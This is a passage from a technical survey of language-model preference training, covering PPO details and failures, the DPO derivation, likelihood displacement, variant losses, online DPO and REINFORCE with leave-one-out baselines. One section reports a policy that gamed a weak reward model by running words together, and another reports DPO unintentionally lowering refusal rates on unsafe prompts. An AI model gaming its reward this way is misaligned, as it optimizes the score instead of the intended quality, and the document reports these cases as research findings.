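The reward model outputs a number at every token but learns from human comparisons only at the end marker, so a program that reads any other position trains on meaningless numbers. In one summary from the 1-billion-parameter policy, the reward model gave 0.65 at the end marker, 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 two tokens earlier. A response without an end marker has no valid score, and Huang and colleagues assigned it −1. This discourages unfinished summaries only if finished ones usually score higher, which depends on the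 reward model's normally arbitrary zero point. They set that point so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

Initializing the critic from the reward model carries over the same mismatch. The critic has to predict the final reward from every partial response, but the reward model's outputs before the end marker are mostly negative and are not predictions of that reward. Training must first correct these outputs, which may explain why Zheng and colleagues found it useful to train the critic in advance. Huang and colleagues still initialized the critic from the reward model, citing earlier evidence that this improves the first policy gradients.

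Advantage whitening subtracts the batch mean from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation. This keeps the size of the policy gradient similar from batch to batch, whatever the scale of the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues also tested optional reward whitening, which made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate. Among summaries of similar length, however, models trained with and without reward whitening performed about equally well.

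Lambert lists other similar bugs, such as including the prompt's tokens in the policy loss or using stored probabilities in place of the current ones. The second bug keeps every ratio near 1, so clipping never activates. But some details matter little, such as padding on the left instead of the right, which changed the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average score by only 0.0005.

### Two failed runs in the reproduction

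Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with the 1-billion-parameter model ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. Both achieved a higher penalized reward, but the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

With a KL coefficient of 0.05, these divergences subtract about 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward. The reward model's scores must have risen by more than that, so the penalty was active but too weak to prevent the exploit. The small reward model was also unreliable, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger ones. Runs with other seeds and the same settings avoided such extreme divergences, so with this reward model the outcome depended partly on the random seed.

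### The cost of finding good settings

Even a single PPO run needs a lot of GPU memory because it uses four networks. Lambert estimates that at 7 billion parameters each, their weights alone take about 56 GB in 16-bit precision. Zheng and colleagues used machines with eight 80 GB GPUs. Huang and colleagues had eight newer GPUs and still moved the reference model and reward model to CPU memory when training the largest policy.

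This expense makes PPO's sensitivity harder to deal with. A team that can afford only a few runs cannot tell whether a failure came from the learning rate, the seed or a misplaced reward. Detecting pattern collapse adds the cost of human or GPT-4 evaluation, because the training curves do not reveal it. The reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict PPO results either. Zheng and colleagues got unsatisfactory results when they started from a reward model saved after 200 training steps, although it was about as accurate as the fully trained version.

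### How much of the reputation is an artifact

The successful runs by Huang and colleagues are the best evidence that PPO's reputation is exaggerated. The researchers used the same learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, for supervised training, reward modeling and PPO at all three model sizes, without searching for a better one. Win rates rose with model size, as in the original work. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

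Broken software probably caused some of the earlier failures. *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reported that prominent practitioners considered the open tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken. Lambert's group built a new PPO implementation that scored 1.2 points higher than DPO on the same data, but the group had less success with other base models.

The settings that worked also varied considerably:

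| Setting | Zheng and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Typical range given by Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Critic learning rate | $1.65\times10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ | – |
| Batch size | 128 | 512 | 256–1,024 |
| GAE $\lambda$ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KL coefficient | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.1 |
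| Weight of the critic's loss | – | 0.1 | 0.5–1 |

The policy learning rates differ by a factor of six, and Huang and colleagues' critic weight is a fifth of the lowest value in Lambert's range, so PPO evidently does not depend on one exact combination of settings. But neither paper reports testing how far its learning rate could change before training fails. Huang and colleagues also took most of their other settings from Stiennon and colleagues, and they worked on summaries of at most 53 tokens, so credit for the reward had to be assigned across relatively few tokens.

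The reproduction weakens the claim that PPO needs a new hyperparameter search for every model, at least for short text. It also supports the complaint about code, since the single learning rate worked only with many other details carefully implemented. PPO still needs as much memory as before.

### Reasoning and agent training in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers mostly used verifiable rewards and much longer responses, and they still reported instability. *Turn-PPO* (2025), which trains models to act over several turns, found that even slight changes to the policy's or critic's learning rate could make training fail. The critic's rate had to be 5 to 10 times the policy's, although Huang and colleagues had trained on short summaries without following this ratio and had no trouble. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found a milder trade-off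 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning an arithmetic game. A higher learning rate improved accuracy faster but made it fluctuate more, and an entropy bonus lowered accuracy.

PPO can be unstable even when the ratio between the critic's and the policy's learning rates is suitable. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) set the critic's rate at ten times the policy's and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematical problems it could already solve, so any sound method should reach nearly full reward. With default settings from verl, an open training library, PPO's reward rose and then collapsed. Training became stable when they limited the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.99 made training unstable again, until they restricted the critic's predictions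 to the possible range of rewards.

Qi and colleagues also advise against advantage whitening, a standard part of earlier recipes. Near the end of training, three advantages might be 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Whitening turns them into about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the update strongly lowers the probability of a response that was slightly better than expected. Without whitening, their policy reached a similar training reward and did better on a separate mathematics test.

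PPO differs from ordinary policy-gradient methods by reusing each batch for several gradient steps, but this reuse can also make training unstable. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reviews 74 runs of PPO and a reward-free variant on mathematical problems. Of the 45 runs with one step per batch, 8 failed, but none of the seven that used ordinary PPO with labeled outcomes did. In representative runs with several steps per batch, training collapsed or diverged within 200 steps. These were logged development runs that differed in other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of reusing data. Clipping has no effect with one step per batch, so the stable version of PPO is an ordinary policy gradient with a critic.

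*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPO's reward collapsed repeatedly even with on-policy training. The experiments trained a 9-billion-parameter model on coding problems and cut off responses at 32,768 tokens. Leaving the unfinished responses out of both policy and critic training caused a different and worse failure, because the objective became the average reward of finished responses. Suppose the policy finishes 80% of its responses with an average reward of 0.5, and later finishes 20% with an average of 0.7. The objective has improved, but if unfinished responses earn nothing, the overall average reward has fallen from 0.40 to 0.14. In the experiment, the share of unfinished responses approached 100%.

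EasyPPO excludes unfinished responses from policy training but still uses them to train the critic. It also gives prompts with highly variable rewards less weight in the critic's loss, so that their noise does not dominate the update. Its best scores were 15% above ordinary PPO's in coding, 2% in mathematics and 9% in search tasks, though each figure comes from a single run. The method estimates reward variability from 16 or 32 responses per prompt, so it needs both a critic and the groups of responses that critic-free methods use instead of one.

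## DPO and other direct preference methods (2023–2026)

RLHF with PPO trains a reward model, samples new responses throughout training and keeps four networks in memory. Direct preference methods train the policy on human comparisons with a supervised loss, so they need neither a separate reward model nor a critic. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the best known of these methods, DPO, from the same KL-penalized objective that PPO maximizes.

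### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward $r$. For a policy $\pi$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big]$$

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward and rescales the results to sum to 1:

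$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

By this definition, $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+r/\beta=\log\pi^*+\log Z$. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

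The toy policy from earlier can serve as the reference model. It gives response A (reward 1) probability 0.25 and response B (reward 0) probability 0.75. At $\beta=1$, $Z=0.25e+0.75=1.43$, so the optimal probability of A is 0.475. At $\beta=0.1$, it is 0.9999.

For a language model $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving for the reward:

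$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

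This gives the probability of a human choice in terms of the policy alone. The last step replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ the implicit reward, and the DPO loss makes the observed choices as probable as possible under it:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

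The DPO loss is the reward model's training loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. The DPO paper notes that $\beta\log Z(x)$ acts as a baseline in RLHF, and that omitting it can make the policy gradient very noisy. DPO needs no baseline because this term cancels in its loss.

### The gradient and a worked example

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

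A gradient step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. Each pair's weight in the gradient depends on its margin, $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0, every pair has a weight of 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. A pair with a margin of −3, which the implicit reward ranks wrongly, has a weight of 0.95, and a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

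Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the policy's log-ratios to the reference model are $+2$ for the chosen response and $-1$ for the rejected one. The chosen response is then 7.4 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and the rejected one is 0.37 times as likely. The margin is $0.1\times(2+1)=0.3$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.3})=0.554$ and the weight is 0.43.

Log-ratios of $-5$ and $-8$ also give a margin of $0.1\times(-5+8)=0.3$, with the same loss and the same weight. But the chosen response is 148 times less likely than before, and the rejected one about 3,000 times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

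A small $\beta$ makes such large movements easier. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight reaches 0.05 only when the two log-ratios are about 29 nats apart.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO's form of the reward loses no generality. If $\beta>0$ and the reference model gives every response a positive probability, any reward function can be written as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. DPO training reaches the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$ only if human choices also follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons are plentiful and cover the whole range of responses, the network can represent $\pi^*$, and the optimizer finds it.

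Many preference datasets contain only one judgment per pair. The observed preference for the chosen response is then 100%, which the Bradley–Terry model can match only with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as this difference grows, whatever the value of $\beta$, and only early stopping or the limits of the network keep the policy near the reference model.

Coverage is a harder problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proved that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty applies only to responses in the dataset, so a policy can move probability to unseen responses without penalty. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those in the data, the optimal policy under that objective makes every response in the data, including the chosen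 ones, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) as likely as the reference model does. The result shows only that the loss does not favor the intended objective over the flawed one, not that DPO training ends at such a policy.

The preference model can also be wrong. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Separate reward models have the same defect, so avoiding one does not help.

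### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large continued the first two to eight tokens of a film review, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and grouped them into all six possible pairs. They trained 22 policies with different algorithms and settings, measuring reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Both methods have the same objective, so this is evidence that PPO optimized it less efficiently.

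The summarization experiment used the TL;DR dataset and human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. At high temperatures, PPO's quality fell to that of the base model, while DPO's was more stable. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

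In comparisons with PPO, people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 54% of the time when its instructions asked for conciseness, but only 47% when they did not, because it tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations and Pythia-2.8B. DPO matched or beat the best of 128 samples chosen by a reward model, and it was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's preferred responses. The experiment had no working PPO baseline. The team could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute.

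The original DPO experiments involved little tuning, with default settings of $\beta=0.1$, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, except that summarization used $\beta=0.5$. At a time when many PPO runs were failing, this ease of use probably contributed as much to DPO's popularity as its win rates did.

### Likelihood displacement

Several groups soon noticed that chosen responses became less likely during DPO training, as in the example with log-ratios of $-5$ and $-8$. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement and studied where the probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

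In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on a single prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with, and both responses were one token long. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen and rejected tokens | Probability of the chosen token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
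| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Only variants such as "yes" |

Long responses, conflicting training examples and limited model capacity, the causes proposed in earlier work, cannot explain a failure with one prompt and one-token responses.

Razin and colleagues attribute it to how a language model represents tokens. The model computes a vector for the text so far, its *hidden embedding*, and each token's logit is the inner product of that vector with a vector for the token. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, including much of their common meaning. The step may then raise some third token's logit more than the chosen token's.

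Suppose the probabilities of No, Yes and Never are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and a step changes their logits by 0.08, 0.40 and −0.08. The new probabilities are 0.825, 0.134 and 0.041. The DPO loss has fallen because No is now 20 times as likely as Never, up from 17 times, but both have become less likely, and Yes has gained the probability they lost.

For longer responses, the theory leads to a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $h_w$ for the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen response and $h_l$ for the sum over the rejected one,

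$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle h_w,h_l\rangle-\|h_w\|^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. The derivation makes the strong simplification that hidden embeddings are freely adjustable parameters, so Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on real networks. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. On the UltraFeedback dataset, training on higher-scoring subsets reduced the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on low-scoring subsets increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

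The most worrying result came from safety training, where DPO made models less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. The team sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from models that already refused most of them, and labeled refusals as better. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals and so were very similar. DPO training then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so the drop was not a trade-off with helpfulness.

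Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Much of the displacement in general instruction following may be benign, since DPO had improved many models on that task. Razin and colleagues do not conclude that displacement usually does harm.

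### IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Other methods change the DPO loss, the data it needs or the role of the reference model. In the formulas below, $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the log-ratios of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability for the chosen and rejected responses. The DPO loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta(u_w-u_l))$.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses the endless growth of the margin. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, its developers started from a more general objective, which maximizes a function $\Psi$ of the probability that people prefer the policy's response to another one, minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\tau$. Setting $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same optimum as DPO under the Bradley–Terry model. This function goes to infinity as the preference approaches certainty,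 so it can overwhelm any penalty. IPO uses the probability itself, $\Psi(q)=q$, which never exceeds 1 and does not require the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(u_w-u_l-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

At $\tau=0.1$ the target gap is 5 nats, and a larger gap raises the loss again. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this controls only the ratio of the two probabilities and does not keep either near its reference value. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO.

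Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) does not need pairs. According to *KTO* (2024), it learns from single responses that carry a label of desirable or undesirable. These are easier to collect than comparisons, since a thumbs-up button is enough. With $u$ for the log-ratio of a response, the loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\lambda_y-v,\qquad v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(u-z_0)\big)&\text{if desirable}\\\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-u)\big)&\text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

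where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ to match the label. Developers can use these two weights to compensate for an unequal number of good and bad examples. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The idea comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, as *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) describes. Because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, examples far from the reference point have little influence, which helps when some labels are wrong.

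Simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m_w-m_l)-\gamma\big),\qquad m=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $m_w$ and $m_l$ are the averages for the chosen and rejected responses, $|y|$ is the length in tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should win. SimPO addresses a mismatch in DPO, whose training loss depends on the reference model while text generation uses only the policy's probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −30 and the rejected one −20, and the policy gives them −28 and −21. The log-ratios are $+2$ and $-1$, so DPO's implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy is still about 1,100 times as likely to write the rejected response. SimPO would keep raising the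 probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *MDPO* (2025) explains that dividing by length keeps the model from favoring long but poor responses.

Dropping the reference model saves memory, though *SimPO* (2024) notes that DPO could save as much by computing the reference log-probabilities in a separate pass. SimPO also has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

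Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also does without a reference model, and it combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}}=-\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\Big),\qquad\mathrm{odds}(y)=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

with $p$ the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The first term is ordinary supervised training on the chosen response. Its weakness alone is that it does not discourage bad responses, which often share most of their wording with good ones. The second term supplies that contrast. If $p$ is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the second term is $0.51\lambda$. In *ORPO* (2024), the method's win rate against DPO rose with model size. Two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models trained with it scored 11.33%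 and 12.20% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures wins against a strong baseline model.

These losses treat displacement differently, as the earlier example shows. The table uses the reference log-probabilities of −30 and −20 and assumes 20 tokens per response.

| Method and settings | Loss at log-ratios $+2$ and $-1$ | Loss at log-ratios $-5$ and $-8$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.554 | 0.554 |
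| IPO, $\tau=0.1$ | 4 | 4 |
| KTO, $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=0$, both weights 1, sum of both responses | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| SimPO, $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ | 1.868 | 1.868 |
| ORPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.497 | 1.844 |

Only ORPO's loss is clearly higher after displacement, because of its supervised term. KTO scores each response separately, but in this example its lower loss on the rejected response nearly offsets its higher loss on the chosen one.

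By 2024 the TRL library offered seven losses for DPO training. Interconnects observed that year that the choice of algorithm variant usually mattered less than the choice among popular preference datasets.

### New losses against displacement

Work from 2026 still treats displacement as an open problem. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes several forms: the log-probabilities of both responses can fall together, probability can concentrate on outputs the model was already confident in, and the probability of already unlikely responses can fall disproportionately. The DPO loss permits all of these because it controls only the margin.

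Pipano and colleagues changed the penalty from which DPO is derived. KL divergence belongs to a family of measures that average a function $f$ of the probability ratio $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference distribution. Replacing it gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)\big)$$

KL corresponds to $f(t)=t\log t$. Its derivative is $\log t+1$, and the 1 cancels, leaving the DPO loss. The function has its minimum at $t=1/e\approx 0.37$, which is the source of the 37% in their coverage result. They therefore require a function whose minimum is at 1 or above. They also prove that the loss remains valid without the usual requirement that $f$ be convex, provided $f'(t)$ goes to $-\infty$ as $t$ approaches 0.

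The choice $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$ satisfies both conditions and gives the SquaredPO loss. This loss is equivalent to DPO with a separate coefficient $\beta/t$ for each response, which rises as the response becomes less likely. Suppose the chosen response has a log-ratio of 0 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of $-4$. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO has a margin of 0.4, and its gradient still has a weight of 0.40. SquaredPO has a margin of 21.8, so its gradient is practically zero.

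SquaredPO does not penalize displacement as such. Its loss is also nearly zero at log-ratios of $-5$ and $-8$, lower than at $+2$ and $-1$. Any protection must come from how training proceeds, in particular from the gradient fading before the policy has moved that far. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, Pipano and colleagues report competitive performance and less displacement than with DPO.

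*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to the implicit reward, which training does not normalize over unseen responses. It proposes an extra term that conserves the total probability of each pair. If two responses start out equally likely, log-ratios of $-5$ and $-8$ reduce their total probability to 0.35% of its original value. The DPO loss ignores this change, but the extra term would penalize it. The paper also examines why DPO and SimPO improve generated text despite displacing probability, which supports the view that displacement is often benign.

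*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) focuses on noisy preference pairs, whose responses are too similar to give a clear signal. It replaces the gradient of a fixed loss with trial changes to the parameters, and counts a change as favorable if it makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. A change that makes both responses less likely would fail this test, although it can reduce the DPO loss.

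### Online and iterative DPO

None of these losses provides information about responses outside the dataset. Online and iterative DPO get this information by sampling new responses during training. Each round goes as follows.

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt.
2. People, a reward model or another language model pick a better and a worse one.
3. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss.
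4. The next round starts from the updated policy.

Iterative DPO does this in a few large rounds, while fully online DPO samples new responses for every batch. If an earlier round moved probability to a bad response that was not in the data, the policy will generate that response, and the evaluator can reject it. Theoretical results also support using fresh samples. Razin and colleagues note that most existing guarantees for DPO assume sufficient coverage, online data or very restricted forms of training data.

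Sampling pairs from the model once, before training, is not enough to prevent displacement, which occurred in the refusal experiments even though the pairs came from the models themselves. Later rounds of sampling may make displacement more likely, because an improved model tends to produce two similar responses. The choice of pairs therefore remains important.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) gives the computation needed for sampling and the instability caused by poor samples as the main objections to online methods. Some versions of iterative DPO therefore filter out poor samples before training. SPIN, a self-play method, avoids external evaluators, and SELM actively explores new responses instead of relying on chance to produce them.

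An alternative that takes fewer resources is to keep the fixed dataset and reweight it. WPO, one of the methods that Song reviews, gives less weight to pairs that the current policy is unlikely to generate. This makes the data more like on-policy samples, much as an importance ratio does, but it cannot add responses that are missing from the dataset.

Interconnects reported in 2024 that everyone recommended variants of online DPO, but that these had not yet led to meaningfully better open models. By 2026 Song could list a family of online methods. These methods are less simple than the original DPO because training again involves generating text and scoring it, often with a reward model, but they still do not need a critic.

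## The return to REINFORCE and the dispute over the critic (2023–2026)

Direct preference methods avoid PPO by giving up reinforcement learning, whereas *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) keeps reinforcement learning and drops most of PPO. It argues that PPO solves problems that RLHF mostly does not have. A control agent starts from random parameters, so its gradient estimates are noisy and one bad update can ruin it. A language model starts from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. In the paper's Llama-7B dialogue model, the most likely next token had a probability of about 60% once the first token was fixed, and the top 16 of 32,000 tokens together had over 90%. The reward also arrives only once per response, so a critic has no intermediate rewards to predict.

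Some laboratories were already training language models using REINFORCE with a learned baseline, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes, and DeepMind's A2C training of Sparrow was effectively the same method. Ahmadian and colleagues added tests of which parts of PPO matter.

### PPO with parts removed

They first varied $\lambda$ in generalized advantage estimation while training Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, where the critic is only a baseline, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ was lowered to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. In this setting, bias from the critic's errors did more harm than noise did.

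Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it from both the policy and the critic either made no difference or slightly improved the reward. But these runs took only two gradient steps per batch, and clipping cannot take effect on the first, so the result is weak evidence about runs that reuse each batch more heavily.

With $\lambda=1$ and no clipping or importance ratios, PPO becomes what the paper calls vanilla policy gradient, which still has a critic and treats each token as an action. The researchers compared it with REINFORCE, which treats the whole response as one action and uses the average of past rewards as its baseline. REINFORCE did as well or better, and they concluded that RLHF does not need to model partial responses. The comparison tests that conclusion only indirectly, because with a single final reward both methods multiply every token's gradient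 by the same return, so they differ only in the baseline and the handling of the KL penalty. The test shows that a running average can replace a critic in this setting.

### The leave-one-out baseline

A running average ignores how hard each prompt is. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues took from work by Kool and colleagues in 2019, samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and uses the mean reward of the other $k-1$ as the baseline for each:

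$$\hat g=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R(x,y_i)-b_i\big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R(x,y_j)$$

The policy samples the responses independently, so $b_i$ carries no information about $y_i$. The expectation of their product therefore splits in two, and the second factor is zero by the general baseline proof:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[b_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]=0$$

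Each of the $k$ terms is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and so is their average.

Suppose four responses to a prompt have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct response's baseline is the average of the other three rewards, which is 0, so its advantage is 1. Each wrong response has a baseline of $(1+0+0)/3=1/3$ and an advantage of $-1/3$. If all four responses have the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

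The toy policy from earlier, which draws A (reward 1) with probability 0.25 and B (reward 0) otherwise, shows how much noise RLOO removes. With four samples and no baseline, the gradient estimate has a mean of 0.1875 and a variance of 0.026. RLOO has the same mean and a variance of 0.018. Using the exact expected reward as the baseline would lower the variance to 0.012, so RLOO with four samples achieves slightly more than half of that reduction. Adding 2 to both rewards raises the variance without a baseline to 0.35 but doesn't change RLOO's.

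With two responses, the estimate becomes

$$\hat g=\tfrac12\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

DPO's gradient contains the same difference of log-probability gradients as RLOO's. DPO weights this difference by how badly its implicit reward ranks the pair, while RLOO weights it by the pair's actual reward gap and uses fresh samples.

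### Win rates against PPO, DPO and RAFT

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR summaries and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogues. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with human-written summaries or with the preferred responses in the dialogue dataset. RAFT, one of the alternatives, samples $k$ responses and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward.

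| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $k=4$ | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, $k=2$ | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, $k=4$ | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RAFT, $k=2$ | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE, average-reward baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

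RLOO beat RAFT in every comparison at equal $k$ and was less sensitive to errors in the reward. Adding random noise to the scores lowered RAFT's reward much more than RLOO's, because RAFT learns only from the top-ranked response and noise can put the wrong response first.

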